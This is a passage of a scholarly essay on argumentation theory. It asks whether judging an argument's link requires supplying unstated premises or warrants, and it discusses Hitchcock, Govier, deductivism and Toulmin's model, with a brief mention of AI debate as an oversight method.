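# Does judging whether a conclusion follows require finding the argument's unstated premises or warrants?

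## What an argument's link is, and what may be left unsaid

In logic, an argument consists of one or more statements, the premises, that someone offers as reasons for accepting another, the conclusion. Argumentation theory is the study of how people argue in practice, in courtrooms, newspapers and ordinary conversation, and of what makes their arguments good or bad. Evaluating an argument means asking whether its premises are true and, separately, how well they would support the conclusion if they were. This support is the argument's link, and it can be weak even when nobody disputes the premises.

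In *Enthymematic Arguments* (1985), the philosopher David Hitchcock imagines someone who argues that nuclear weapons have prevented a war between the superpowers, because no such war has broken out since both sides acquired them. The premise is true, but the same reasoning would credit new cars with keeping the peace between two neighbours who have not fought since each of them bought one. Nuclear weapons may well have prevented a war, but the absence of a war is, taken alone, a poor reason for thinking so. A true conclusion does not repair a bad link either. In "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Mongolia", the premise and the conclusion are both true but unrelated.

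The strictest kind of link is validity. An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Some arguments are valid because of their form, whatever their subject. For example, if all fish sing and trout are fish, then trout sing. This argument is valid even though its first premise is false. Other arguments are valid because of what their words mean, as in Hitchcock's "Today is Monday, because yesterday was Sunday". The new cars example illustrates the usual way to show that an argument's form does not guarantee its conclusion. The critic keeps the form, changes the subject matter, and looks for a case with true premises and a false conclusion. Finding such a case settles the question of form, but failing to find one is less conclusive because the critic may have missed it.

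Hitchcock observes that most arguments outside mathematics and carefully written philosophy are not valid. Many of them are still good. "It is cold, so I should put on my coat", an example Hitchcock takes from the critical-thinking theorist Robert Ennis, is invalid because the speaker might be about to step into a heated car, but hardly anyone would call it a bad reason for putting on a coat. So finding that an argument is invalid does not settle whether it is good, and because most arguments are invalid, it does little to separate good ones from bad ones.

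### The marijuana argument

Another example in Hitchcock's paper reappears in his later chapter *The Problem of Missing Premises*. The argument has two premises, that marijuana is no more dangerous than alcohol and that alcohol is legal, and its conclusion is that marijuana should be legalised.

The argument is not valid, because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. A legislator could accept both premises and still hold that the legality of alcohol is a historical accident that no sensible government would repeat with a second drug, or that two legal drugs do more harm than one, even if neither is worse than the other. The argument also moves from premises about how dangerous two substances are and what the law currently permits to a conclusion about what the law ought to permit.

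But the marijuana argument has some force, unlike the one about Ulan Bator. Many people see it as a reasonable demand for consistency, and those who resist it seldom call it invalid but look for something wrong with that demand. Hitchcock considers the objection that someone in the nineteenth century could have used the same reasoning to argue for legal heroin, since heroin was no more dangerous than opium, which was legal then. Whether or not it succeeds, this is an objection to the argument's link, since two people could agree on every medical fact about marijuana and alcohol and still disagree about the objection.

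### Why speakers leave things out

The oldest explanation for such gaps is that speakers save their listeners' time. In *Rhetoric*, a treatise on persuasion from the fourth century BC, Aristotle gives the example of Doreius, an athlete. To show that Doreius has won a contest whose prize is a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games. Everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown, so "the hearer adds it himself". Aristotle explains that public speakers do well to use few propositions, because they address untrained people who cannot take in a complicated argument at a glance or follow a long chain of reasoning. The argument is valid only with the familiar fact added, since the speaker's words alone don't rule out a different Olympic prize.

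Aristotle called a public speaker's deductive argument an "enthymeme", and logicians later came to use the word for any argument with a part left unstated. Hitchcock points out that this was not Aristotle's definition. For Aristotle, an enthymeme often had fewer premises than an ordinary deduction, but it did not have to. The Stoics defined it as an incomplete deduction. Aristotle may not even have thought that enthymemes had to be valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, many scholars have accepted Myles Burnyeat's suggestion that they include looser inferences, partly because the examples in the *Rhetoric* do not seem to fit the patterns of Aristotle's own formal logic. One example infers that a man has a fever because he is breathing fast. Aristotle remarks that this can be refuted even if the man is breathing fast, since a man can breathe hard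 without a fever. The inference is uncertain, and not because it leaves out a familiar fact that the hearer could supply.

Hitchcock notes that logicians and textbooks still repeat the explanation from brevity. It suits the Doreius example well, because speaker and audience both know the one missing fact. The marijuana argument is harder to fit. If a supporter left something out, it was presumably something like "any recreational drug that is no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal". That is hardly common knowledge, since opponents more or less deny it, and a supporter who omitted it to avoid boring the audience would have left out the very point in dispute.

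### Back-ups, presuppositions and gap-fillers

People leave a great deal unsaid when they argue, and most of it has no bearing on the link. Ennis (1982) sorted unstated assumptions into kinds, which Helgesson summarises in *What Is Implicit?* (2002). A back-up is an unstated reason for believing one of the stated premises. A presupposition is something that has to be true for a statement to make sense: "Jones has stopped beating her husband" presupposes that Jones used to beat him. A gap-filler is an assumption that combines with the stated premises to support the conclusion.

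Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, illustrates a back-up and a gap-filler with one example: "This wine can't be Port. If it were, it would be sweet." The stated premise, that the wine would be sweet if it were Port, may rest on a back-up, the general belief that Port is sweet. The step from that premise to the conclusion needs a gap-filler, that the wine in the glass is not sweet.

The marijuana argument has examples of all of Ennis's kinds. Figures on overdoses and addiction would be a back-up, since they would help to show that marijuana is no more dangerous than alcohol. The word "legalised" carries the presupposition that marijuana is now illegal. The principle about recreational drugs that are no more dangerous than legal ones would be a gap-filler. A critic who attacks the overdose figures is attacking a premise. A critic who points out that marijuana is already legal in the place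 under discussion shows that the argument is pointless there, but shows nothing about its link. Only the gap-filler concerns the step from the premises to the conclusion, and theorists' disagreements about unstated premises are almost entirely about gap-fillers.

They disagree about where the gaps are. Trudy Govier's chapter *The Problem of Missing Premises* (not Hitchcock's work of the same title) criticises a well-known logic textbook by Irving Copi for its treatment of this argument: Al is older than Bill, and Bill is older than Charlie, so Al is older than Charlie. Copi counts the argument as incomplete until someone adds that "older than" is transitive, meaning that if one person is older than a second, and the second is older than a third, then the first is older than the third. Govier answers that nothing is missing, because the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false.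 In her view, the added premise only lets a student derive the conclusion in the formal system that Copi has taught so far. She adds that if everything an argument takes for granted had to be a premise, the list would never end. The argument about Al also takes for granted that "Al" names the same person each time, and that it names something that has an age.

Govier's more general point is that a gap is a place where the stated premises give less support than they should, and how much they should give depends on what one thinks a good link looks like. Someone who accepts only validity will find a gap in nearly every argument that people actually make, while someone who thinks the cold is a good enough reason for a coat will find far fewer. We therefore cannot settle what is missing by close reading alone.

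### What the arguer meant, whether the conclusion follows, and how to do better

People also look for gap-fillers for different purposes. They may want to find out what the arguer had in mind, to decide whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given, or to improve the argument by building the best case for its conclusion. Burke complains that few writers who offer criteria for unstated premises provide separate criteria for separate purposes, although the enterprises are "quite different".

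What a speaker assumes can differ from what the argument needs, as in an example Hitchcock discusses: "All socialists support trade unions, so you are a socialist." The speaker most likely assumed that the person addressed supports trade unions. But adding this does not make the conclusion follow, because plenty of people who support trade unions are not socialists. A strong enough assumption would be that the person has every property whose possessors all support trade unions, and surely no speaker has ever had that in mind. Hitchcock therefore separates the arguer's assumption from the argument's assumption. Ennis had drawn a similar line between "used" assumptions, which the arguer relied on, and "needed" ones.

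Evidence for what an arguer meant is evidence about the arguer, such as what else they have said, the occasion, and how they answer when asked. Burke illustrates this with Michael Scriven's remark about someone who links a woman's red hair to a bad temper. Such a speaker is slightly more likely to believe this of redheads in general than of red-headed women in particular. That is a guess about the speaker, and it is no evidence that the broader belief is truer.

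Sometimes an argument may have no definite unstated premise to find. Delin, Chittleborough and Delin (1994) argue in *What is an Assumption?* that an unstated assumption need not be a sentence stored in the mind. A person who boils an egg assumes, in a sense, that the egg will not turn into a wombat, but surely never formulated the thought. On their account, an assumption is a limit on what the thinker considers. They report a small, informal experiment from 1967 in which people tried to join nine dots with four straight lines. Most people fail at first because they take it for granted that the lines must stay inside the square of dots. Fifteen people were told after a minute that they were making a false assumption and another fifteen were not, but the two groups took almost the same time on average. This result bears more directly on how hard assumptions are to notice than on what they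 are. But if the account is even roughly right, a supporter of legal marijuana may sincerely be unable to say which principle the argument rested on, because there was no particular principle.

It is harder to separate deciding whether a conclusion follows from improving the case for it, and the definitions in the literature do not help much. Burke's stated aim is to evaluate the strongest argument that the stated premises could support, which already involves some improvement. Ennis (2011), in *The Nature of Critical Thinking*, describes needed assumptions as those that the reasoning needs "to be at its strongest", though they are not logically necessary. Govier is wary of this. Making the strongest version of an opponent's argument, now often called steelmanning, can be generous, but it can also replace what the opponent said with what the critic would have said. Govier asks why, if the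 only aim is to learn whether the conclusion is true, one should pay attention to the stated premises at all instead of simply investigating the conclusion. Somebody who adds figures on the cost of policing and prison numbers to the marijuana argument may end up with a much better case for legalisation, but will have learned nothing about whether the comparison with alcohol supports it.

### Three answers, and a new setting for the question

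To judge whether the conclusion follows, deductivists, who hold that good arguments are valid once fully stated, would add the missing premise and ask whether it is true. Others, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, would state the general rule that licenses the step, which he called a warrant, and ask whether it is sound. An evaluator could also judge directly whether the stated premises support the conclusion, without first stating anything more. All of these evaluators might reach the same verdict on the marijuana argument, but they would be examining different things and could go wrong in different places.

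The same choice comes up in AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human or model judge decides between them. It is meant for questions the judge could not reliably answer alone, so the judge has to rely heavily on the debaters' reasons. Even a judge who has verified every statement in a debate must still decide whether those statements support the answer the debater drew from them.

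## Adding premises until the argument is valid

Deductivists turn the question of whether an argument's premises support its conclusion into a question about whether some further statement is true. In a method called reconstruction, the evaluator rewrites the argument as an explicit list of premises and a conclusion, then adds hidden premises, claims that the arguer did not state, until the argument is valid. Stephen Thomas taught this method in a textbook, *Practical Reasoning in Natural Language*, which Govier quotes at length. Thomas argues that once every inference is "ironclad", any remaining doubt about the conclusion must be doubt about a premise. Students can then check whether each premise is true instead of judging how well one claim supports another.

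Adding the missing premise is attractive because it can turn a disagreement into one about a claim that can be tested. People who disagree about whether a conclusion follows often can't take the discussion further, because one of them sees a connection and the other doesn't. If they disagree instead about whether every recreational drug that is no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal, they can check that claim against particular drugs.

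The philosopher Leo Groarke, who defended deductivism in a series of papers from 1992 on, argued that a valid argument need not establish anything for certain, so the fact that everyday arguments seldom do is no objection to treating them as valid. As Godden reports in *Deductivism as an interpretive strategy*, Groarke described valid arguments as "certainty preserving" and not "certainty establishing". Someone who is only fairly sure of the premises can use a valid argument to become fairly sure of the conclusion. Groarke also appealed to simplicity, according to *Logical Dialectics* (2002). If we can understand every ordinary argument as an attempt at a valid one, we do not need a separate class of inductive arguments, whose premises only make their conclusions plausible.

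Ennis denies that every argument is really deductive but prefers to reconstruct arguments that way, because an evaluator who has to write out each doubtful step is less likely to miss one (quoted in Shecaira 2018, *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction*). A court case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* shows the benefit, although the encyclopedia is not defending deductivism there. A Humane Society co-ordinator supported a prison sentence for an organiser of dog fights because the usual minor penalties would not deter enough. The encyclopedia adds two hidden premises, that penalties should deter and that prison would deter more. Evidence could in principle settle the second, but the first is a moral claim. A reader of the co-ordinator's original remark could easily miss that there were two claims to dispute.

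Shecaira gives the same advice to arguers. Groarke had analysed the argument "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted" by adding the hidden premise that no politicians can be trusted. Shecaira doubts that a reasonable speaker would accept such a sweeping premise, and imagines a friend questioning the speaker until they reach a narrower one: around election time, one cannot trust politicians on matters close to their party's programme. A speaker aiming for a valid argument would have had to work this out beforehand. Shecaira thinks terse arguments do harm because some listeners stay unconvinced without being able to say what is wrong, while others agree only because the doubtful part was left unstated. Shecaira claims that if arguments were valid, people would know better what they were agreeing or disagreeing about, but not that they would agree more overall.

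### Hitchcock's procedure

Hitchcock's 1985 paper gives a procedure for finding the premise to add. The marijuana argument, from the same paper, is a good one to try it on.

The evaluator first joins the stated premises with "and" and links them to the conclusion in a single "if" statement, called the argument's associated conditional: "If marijuana is no more dangerous than alcohol and alcohol is legal, then marijuana should be legalised." Anyone who draws the conclusion from those premises assumes at least this conditional.

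To show why the evaluator should not stop here, Hitchcock considers the argument that the contraceptive Depo-Provera is safe because it is effective. At the time, people agreed that the drug was effective but not on whether it was safe. Suppose that it is safe. Then "If Depo-Provera is effective, it is safe" is true in the logician's usual sense, in which an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. But the argument is still bad. A natural reply is that another contraceptive, the Dalkon Shield, was effective but not safe. That reply has no bearing on a statement about Depo-Provera alone, so if it is a good reply, the arguer must have relied on something more general.

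To find the more general statement, the evaluator replaces terms that occur more than once with variables. In the marijuana argument these are "marijuana", "alcohol" and "legal". Replacing all three gives the statement that if x is no more dangerous than y, and y has some property, then x should have that property too. This is absurd, since nobody thinks marijuana should have alcohol's chemical composition. Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, offers a more ordinary counterexample. Driving a car is no more dangerous than cycling, which requires no licence, but hardly anyone concludes that drivers should not need one. The evaluator should therefore keep "legal" and replace only the other two terms.

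Replacing only "marijuana" gives the statement that if alcohol is legal, anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal. This is too narrow, because it would make the objection about opium and heroin irrelevant, and that objection does seem relevant. The evaluator should therefore replace both "marijuana" and "alcohol", which gives the statement that anything no more dangerous than something legal should itself be legal.

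The remaining question is what "anything" covers. If it covers activities, a critic can object that driving without a seat belt is no more dangerous than hang-gliding, which is legal, yet many people think it should be illegal. Hitchcock finds this objection unfair because the arguer was comparing two mood-altering drugs. Restricting the statement to drugs gives the principle from the previous section, that any recreational drug no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal. Sometimes the restriction comes from the context. Ennis described a class in which pupils had to say whether words ending in "-ing" were participles or gerunds. One pupil explained that a word was a gerund because it was the subject of a sentence. Many subjects are not gerunds, but this was a good reason among the words the class was discussing.

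The general policy is to replace as many repeated terms as possible, over as wide a range as possible, except where the context or plausibility requires holding back. The result is a covering generalisation, a general statement of which the argument is one instance. The policy also gives sensible results where the missing premise is plainly a particular fact. For example, someone who argues that Depo-Provera is safe because any drug that has passed every stage of American testing is safe has obviously assumed that Depo-Provera passed. The repeated term is "safe", and replacing it gives the statement that Depo-Provera has every property shared by all drugs that have passed. This odd-looking statement is equivalent to the obvious assumption. If it is true, Depo-Provera has passed, because having passed is one of the shared properties. Conversely, if Depo-Provera has passed, it has every property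 that all such drugs share.

Hitchcock meant the procedure only for arguments that we should not judge by some non-deductive standard, and by the end of the paper preferred to call the covering generalisation a rule of inference rather than a premise. In later work Hitchcock gave up hidden premises. Still, a deductivist can add the covering generalisation as a premise, along with the minor addition that marijuana and alcohol are both recreational drugs.

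### Too many ways to make an argument valid

Most of the difficulties with deductivism arise because adding the associated conditional, "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true," makes any argument valid. Even "two plus two is four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Mongolia" becomes valid with this addition. The added conditional is also true in the logician's sense, since Ulan Bator is the capital of Mongolia. But as Hitchcock points out, the only way to show that the conditional is true is to show that the conclusion is true, which is what the argument was supposed to do.

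Reading the "if" more strongly, so that it says the premises really are a reason for the conclusion, does not help either. The added premise is then worth examining, but examining it is the same job as examining the original link. Govier concludes that the associated conditional is no easier and no harder to assess than the unreconstructed argument, and would ban it from the list of hidden premises. The expanded argument also has an associated conditional of its own, so an evaluator who thought the first one necessary would have to go on adding them for ever, a regress that Lewis Carroll made famous. (Some theorists use the probability of the associated conditional to measure the strength of a link, but they do not need to add it as a premise to do that.)

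An evaluator who looks for a more informative premise will find many candidates, because any statement that entails the associated conditional will make the argument valid. For the marijuana argument, these include principles about recreational drugs, all drugs, all substances and everything whatsoever, and adding an irrelevant truth to any of them produces another candidate. Hitchcock also cites Craig's interpolation theorem. In the standard logic of "all" and "some", whenever one formula entails another, there is a formula between them that uses only the vocabulary they share. Hitchcock infers that there will be an alternative between any proposed hidden premise and the associated conditional.

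This is a problem for Thomas's account of how to show that an argument is unsound. Finding a false hidden premise is not enough, since some other addition might make the argument valid without any falsehood. Thomas therefore held that an argument is unsound only if every possible set of additions contains a falsehood. Because nobody can check them all, he allowed students to check only the "reasonable" attempts. Govier finds this unsatisfactory in practice and in theory. Students have to know which attempts are reasonable, and they can't use validity to decide, because every attempt produces a valid argument.

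### Hardin's twentieth child

Govier works through the problem on an argument by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote in *Science* in 1970 that it should be easy to limit a woman's reproduction by sterilising her at the birth of her nth child. Readers who find this shocking should imagine that n is 20. Since that is not shocking, Hardin continues, they should let n diminish until population control becomes achievable. Govier thinks the inference simply mistaken, because there is an enormous moral difference between the twentieth child and whichever child population control might require. A deductivist would have to express the mistake as a false premise, and Govier offers these candidates:

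- If it is permissible to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, it is permissible to sterilise her at whatever point population control requires.
- If it is permissible to perform an operation on a woman in an extreme case, it is permissible to perform it in a less extreme but socially significant case.
- Whenever it is permissible to do something in an extreme case, it is permissible to do it in a less extreme but socially significant case.

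The premise about sterilisation is the associated conditional, so it repeats the argument. The premises about operations and about doing something in general add content that a critic can challenge. The most general premise has a decisive counterexample. A government may perhaps close off a city during an outbreak of plague, but it would be strange to conclude that it may do so every flu season, even though flu is a socially significant problem.

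But Hardin did not mention cities or plague, and could reasonably answer that the critic had refuted an argument he did not make. Govier argues that the general premises are doubtful as interpretations for the same reason they are useful to a critic. They go beyond what Hardin said, which makes them much easier to attack than his original inference. A reconstruction can be valid and easy to criticise without being faithful to the content and intent of the original argument. Govier compares it to a portrait, which can be beautiful without resembling the sitter.

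Hardin's instruction to let n diminish suggests another candidate, which may be closer to the text than any of these: if it is permissible to sterilise a woman after n children, it is permissible to do so after one fewer. Applied repeatedly, this premise takes us from twenty to two without a sweeping claim about operations or governments. It is also quite hard to refute on the spot, because a critic may be certain that twenty and two are different without being able to name the number at which the step fails. Here it seems easier to judge directly that the conclusion does not follow than to make the judgement about the premise that is supposed to replace it.

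Sometimes none of the general statements is natural, and several premises have to be added. Govier discusses a short passage in which Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield argue that the chemist Lavoisier helped to create our common sense, so the common sense of Voltaire's day differed from ours, and we should therefore distrust the "obviousness" of the idea that fire is not a substance. Trying to make these two steps valid without the associated conditional or a generalisation of it, Govier adds five premises, including that no two sets of common-sense beliefs are identical unless they arose at the same time, and is still not sure that they are enough. It is hard to believe that the passage already contained all of these premises.

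### Are there any bad inferences?

Govier's broadest objection is that on a thoroughgoing deductivist view, no inference is bad. If every argument implicitly contains whatever premises it needs to be valid, then all arguments, once reconstructed, have equally good inferences, and the inference in Hardin's argument is as good as any in a geometry proof. Arguments can differ only in whether their premises are true. Logic then prepares arguments for criticism but has no part in the criticism itself, and the fallacies that logicians have catalogued since antiquity disappear.

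Deductivists can reply that the fallacies still show up as false premises. Hitchcock considers someone who argues that Samantha is trustworthy because she has red hair. One could say that hair colour is irrelevant and the conclusion does not follow. Hitchcock prefers to say that the argument depends on the false assumption that red-haired people are trustworthy, because this makes explicit the belief about hair and character that the critic is relying on. Calling hair colour "irrelevant" can hide that belief, since it sounds like a purely logical criticism that requires no knowledge of the subject. I see little other reason to prefer one description to the other in a case like this.

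Formal fallacies are harder to translate. Hitchcock gives the example of inferring that Charles works with graphite from the premises that people who work with graphite have black stains on their hands and that Charles has such stains. Every term in this argument occurs at least twice, so replacing all of them with variables leaves the purely formal principle that x has property F if x has property G and everything with F has G. That principle is false as a matter of logic, which seems the right diagnosis. But if the evaluator replaces only "Charles", the hidden premise is that if everyone who works with graphite has black stains on their hands, then anyone with such stains works with graphite. This is not so implausible, and Hitchcock admits not knowing how to respond.

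Good arguments that are not valid, like the one from the cold to putting on a coat, are a more serious problem for the deductivist than bad ones. The covering generalisation, that one should put on a coat whenever it is cold, is false because of cases like the heated car. The deductivist must either condemn the argument or replace the false premise with a true one. A new premise can exclude heated cars, but there are other exceptions, and the only way to cover them all is to add that nothing else makes a coat unnecessary. Deciding whether that is true requires deciding whether the cold is a good enough reason for a coat, which was the original question. Govier makes the general point that a false added premise counts against the original argument only if that argument was meant to be valid.

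### What the arguer was aiming at

Groarke and David Godden disagree about whether we may assume that arguers are trying to make valid arguments. Godden distinguishes two claims called deductivism. One is the evaluative claim that all good arguments are valid, and the other is the interpretive claim that we should understand ordinary arguments as attempts at valid ones. If the evaluative claim were true, the interpretive claim would follow fairly naturally, since it would be odd to read people as aiming at a standard other than validity.

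Godden (2003), in *Reconstruction and Representation*, argues against treating every argument as deductive, because there are several standards of evidence. Under the deductive standard, we accept a conclusion if no counterexample is possible. But we might also accept one if the only counterexamples are very improbable, or if nobody has found one yet. Groarke thought that a deductive account could represent these weaker kinds of support as well. Godden answers with a lottery of 1,000 tickets, one of which must win. Each ticket is 99.9 per cent likely to lose. But from 1,000 statements, each saying that a particular ticket will lose, it follows validly that no ticket will win, which is false.

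The lottery example does not quite refute Groarke's claim that validity preserves certainty, because the conclusion of a valid argument is always at least as probable as all its premises being true together, and the 1,000 premises have no chance of all being true. But the example does undermine Thomas's advice to check each premise separately. This matters for a method that works by adding premises. If an evaluator adds five independent premises, each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all five are true is only about 59 per cent.

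Since there are several standards, Godden thinks we need evidence of which one the arguer had in mind. Charity, the policy of reading people in the way that makes the best sense of what they say, cannot replace that evidence. Reading an argument as deductive can burden its author with a stronger position than the one they were defending. Deductivists often reply that evaluators should look at what arguers are committed to rather than what they intend. Godden agrees that arguers are committed to their premises being good reasons, but not that they are committed to their being deductively good ones. *Deductivism as an Interpretive Strategy*, the published reply to Groarke, allows a deductive reading when the arguer is aiming at validity or ought to be, and a mathematician would meet both conditions.

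In *On the Very Concept of an Enthymeme*, Goddu (2016) points out that "W RD" is missing a letter only because "word" has a standard spelling, while there is no standard way for an argument to be complete. This supports Govier's point that gaps depend on the evaluator's standard.

I think Erik Krabbe's response to Godden is the most useful one for practice. Krabbe suggests different kinds of appraisal may need different kinds of analysis. Deductive reconstruction might help two people find issues they should discuss, but be a poor way to decide quickly whether to accept a conclusion. If so, Ennis and Shecaira can keep most of what they want from the method, because they want it to expose assumptions. But it does not follow that an argument fails whenever the exposed premise is false.

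### Choosing a hidden premise

Evaluators who do want to add a premise still have to choose one. Pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of arguments as moves in a discussion to resolve a disagreement, distinguishes the logical minimum, which is the least that will make the argument valid, from the pragmatic optimum, which is the stronger claim to which context commits the speaker. For the argument about Jones, according to Groarke, the logical minimum is that if Jones is a politician, Jones cannot be trusted, and the pragmatic optimum is that no politicians can be trusted. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst were confident that validity and the ordinary norms of conversation together would pick out a single premise. Shecaira's imagined dialogue gives good reason to doubt this, because the speaker ends up with a claim about election time that falls between the minimum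 and the optimum, and probably had no exact generalisation in mind at the start.

The principle of charity favours whichever premise makes the argument best. Hitchcock relies on it to keep "legal" fixed and to leave seat belts out of the marijuana argument, and in such cases it only rules out readings that nobody would defend. Govier worries about stronger versions, because other people may think in ways that strike the evaluator as odd or wrong, and an evaluator who always supplies a sensible premise will never find out. Govier would first select the candidates that fit what the arguer is known to believe and only then apply modest charity. The right amount of charity also depends on the evaluator's purpose. Hitchcock notes that a critic who wants to show that no added premise can rescue an argument has to be as charitable as possible, or the arguer will produce a better premise.

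Paglieri and Woods (2010), in *Enthymemes*, replace charity with parsimony, meaning the least effort for the hearer. On their account, the hearer first rules out notoriously false premises, which the hearer disbelieves and expects every sane speaker to disbelieve. The hearer then chooses the premise that completes the most familiar pattern of inference, and uses existing beliefs only to break ties. For example, hearers who are told "All butterflies are short-lived, so *Psittacula krameri* is short-lived" understand at once that *Psittacula krameri*, which is in fact a parrot, is supposed to be a butterfly, even if they have never heard of it.

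This rule does not always produce a valid argument. For "Every Catholic priest is male, so John is a Catholic priest", Paglieri and Woods supply the premise that John is male, which leaves the argument invalid. They think hearers would sooner believe that the speaker has reasoned badly than that he holds the crazy belief that would make the argument valid. For an argument of the same form, about socialists and trade unions, Hitchcock instead supplied a premise strong enough for the conclusion to follow. The two treatments do not really conflict, because Paglieri and Woods are explaining how people understand each other and Hitchcock was testing an inference. But the most faithful hidden premise can differ from the one a deductivist needs.

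Gilbert (1991), in *The Enthymeme Buster*, recommends testing a candidate premise by asking the arguer about particular cases. Suppose someone says that smoking should be banned because it is bad for you. The obvious candidate is that everything bad for you should be banned, but asking the speaker to endorse or reject a principle they have never considered is awkward and may get a careless answer. It is better to ask, "So then you'd ban alcohol as well?" If the speaker says that alcohol is different because it does not cause cancer, the candidate becomes that all carcinogens should be banned, and the questioner might next ask about dental X-rays. If the speaker would ban alcohol too, the questioner keeps the candidate and can try sugar or salt. If the speaker concedes that alcohol is a similar case but still does not want to ban it, they have to find a different reason for banning smoking.

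The same questions work on the marijuana argument. If asked whether heroin should have been legal in the nineteenth century because opium was, a supporter might answer that opium should not have been legal either. The principle is then that a drug should be legal if it is no more dangerous than one that is *rightly* legal. Asking this one question reveals that the supporter has to show that alcohol ought to be legal, as well as that it is.

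Gilbert's method aims to find out what the speaker actually believes, and Gilbert does not claim that it uncovers a premise that was there all along. An evaluator of a written text cannot question the author and has to guess the answers from other things the author says. Even an author who is present may adopt a principle on the spot in response to the questions. That principle is a fair test of what the author is now prepared to defend, but the argument may be different from the one the author first gave.

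## Stating the link as a warrant or an argument scheme

An evaluator can write out the covering generalisation without adding it to the premises by treating it as a rule of inference, as Hitchcock came to prefer. This idea owes most to Stephen Toulmin, who argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that mathematical logic had little bearing on how people assess arguments in courtrooms, laboratories or ordinary life. He proposed a new way of laying out an argument, based on the questions a challenger might ask someone who has just made an assertion.

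### Toulmin's model

In *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002), Hitchcock retells Toulmin's standard example. A speaker makes the claim that Harry is a British subject. When a challenger asks what supports this, the speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin calls such facts data. A challenger who accepts them can still ask how the speaker gets from Harry's birthplace to his nationality. The speaker can answer with the warrant, "A man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject." If the challenger doubts the warrant too, the speaker can cite its backing, the British Nationality Acts.

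The model also allows for uncertainty. Because the warrant holds only generally, the speaker should say that Harry is *presumably* a British subject. "Presumably" is a qualifier, like "probably" or "necessarily". The speaker may also have to mention circumstances in which the warrant would not apply, for example if neither of Harry's parents was British or if Harry has since changed nationality. Toulmin calls these circumstances the rebuttal, even when the speaker, rather than an opponent, mentions them.

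Toulmin distinguished data, the information from which someone draws a conclusion, from a warrant, which licenses drawing it. The same sentence can serve as either. "All the children in this class have been vaccinated" may report what a nurse found in the children's records, or it may mean that once you learn a child is in this class, you may conclude that the child has been vaccinated. If the nurse has checked every record, then checking the backing for this warrant includes checking the conclusion about any particular child. Toulmin thought such arguments rare. In his own example, the Nationality Acts back the warrant that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject, but they don't mention Harry, so checking them doesn't include checking whether Harry is one.

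Warrants differ between fields mainly because their backing does. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Toulmin, give statutes, systems of classification and census statistics as examples of backing. A lawyer can back the warrant about Bermuda with a statute, but a zoologist who infers that an animal is a mammal because it is a whale relies on a system of classification. Toulmin concluded that the standards for judging arguments vary from field to field, and that a purely formal test is inadequate for most arguments.

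This raises the worry that outsiders could never criticise a field's standards. Astrologers, for example, have settled rules for drawing conclusions from the positions of the planets. James Freeman, one of Toulmin's main critics, therefore proposes to sort warrants by how we could tell they are reliable. According to Hitchcock and Verheij, he distinguishes a priori, empirical, institutional and evaluative warrants. Freeman also requires a warrant to hold in hypothetical cases, which excludes generalisations that are true only by coincidence.

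Some warrants do not seem to belong to any field. In one of Toulmin's own examples, a jealous husband concludes that his wife is having an affair because he saw her walking to the bus stop with a man from her office. His warrant is a bad generalisation about human behaviour that belongs to no organised body of knowledge. The philosopher Ralph Johnson raised this objection, and Hitchcock accepts it and gives up the view that all warrants depend on a field. Many warrants are only rough generalisations from common experience.

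### Is a warrant just another premise?

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, writing with Tjark Kruiger, objected that nobody can tell data and warrants apart in practice. In their example, a speaker who is asked what she has to go on replies that a man born in Bermuda is a British subject. Asked how she gets to her conclusion, she replies that Harry was born in Bermuda. The general statement has become the data and the particular fact has become the warrant. Hitchcock answers that the particular fact is equivalent to a general rule, that whatever is true of men born in Bermuda is true of Harry. The same step turned "Depo-Provera passed every test" into a generalisation. It is correct, but it makes the requirement that warrants be general rather weak, since any particular statement can meet it.

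Hitchcock also tried the distinction on 50 arguments from a random sample of scholarly books and had difficulty with only one. This is decent evidence that an evaluator can usually separate the stated reasons from an unstated rule, but weaker evidence about the disputed cases, in which the arguer states a generalisation and the evaluator has to decide whether it is data or a warrant. Suppose a driving instructor says, "Don't step on the brakes. If you do, your wheels will lock, and if your wheels lock, your car won't turn." Both reasons are general conditionals that look like warrants, but the instructor gives no others, so at least one of them must count as data.

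Hitchcock's solution is to count anything an arguer offers in support as data unless something in the text suggests otherwise. One sign is a generalisation stated after the conclusion, as in "You look very tired, so put off the house-cleaning. You shouldn't exert yourself when you are tired." Another is a mathematician's "by Theorem 6", which names a rule for the step without restating it among the reasons.

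Freeman would leave warrants out of the analysis of a finished argument, because arguers seldom state them and people are not usually aware of the rules they reason by. Hitchcock finds this persuasive and concludes that looking for the warrant is part of evaluating an argument, not of reconstructing it. An evaluator who cannot ask the author "How do you get there?" should ask "How might you get there?" The conclusion follows if at least one justified rule would license the step, so the evaluator does not have to decide which rule is the hidden premise. For example, a rule that all animals born in Bermuda are British subjects would license the conclusion that Harry, who was born there, is a British subject. It would also imply that chickens born there are British subjects, but this does not undermine the argument, because a narrower rule also licenses the conclusion.

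This dispute has an ancient precedent. *Enthymemes, Argumentation Schemes and Topics* (Walton and Macagno, 2009) discusses the argument "This man deserves punishment, for he is a traitor." Alexander of Aphrodisias, an early commentator on Aristotle, held that the audience supplies the missing premise that all traitors deserve punishment. Walton and Macagno imagine the philosopher Antipater, who accepted arguments with a single premise, replying that Alexander has produced a different argument. Alexander's audience reasons partly from a generalisation, whereas the original audience goes straight from treason to punishment.

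### Bermejo-Luque's conditional

Lilian Bermejo-Luque agrees that the warrant is not a premise but denies that it is general. Pinto (2011) sets out and criticises her view in *The Account of Warrants in Bermejo-Luque's Giving Reasons*. On her account, the warrant is "If Harry was born in Bermuda, then Harry is a British subject", with "if" in the logician's sense. This is the argument's associated conditional, and she thinks that anyone who says "so" implicitly asserts it.

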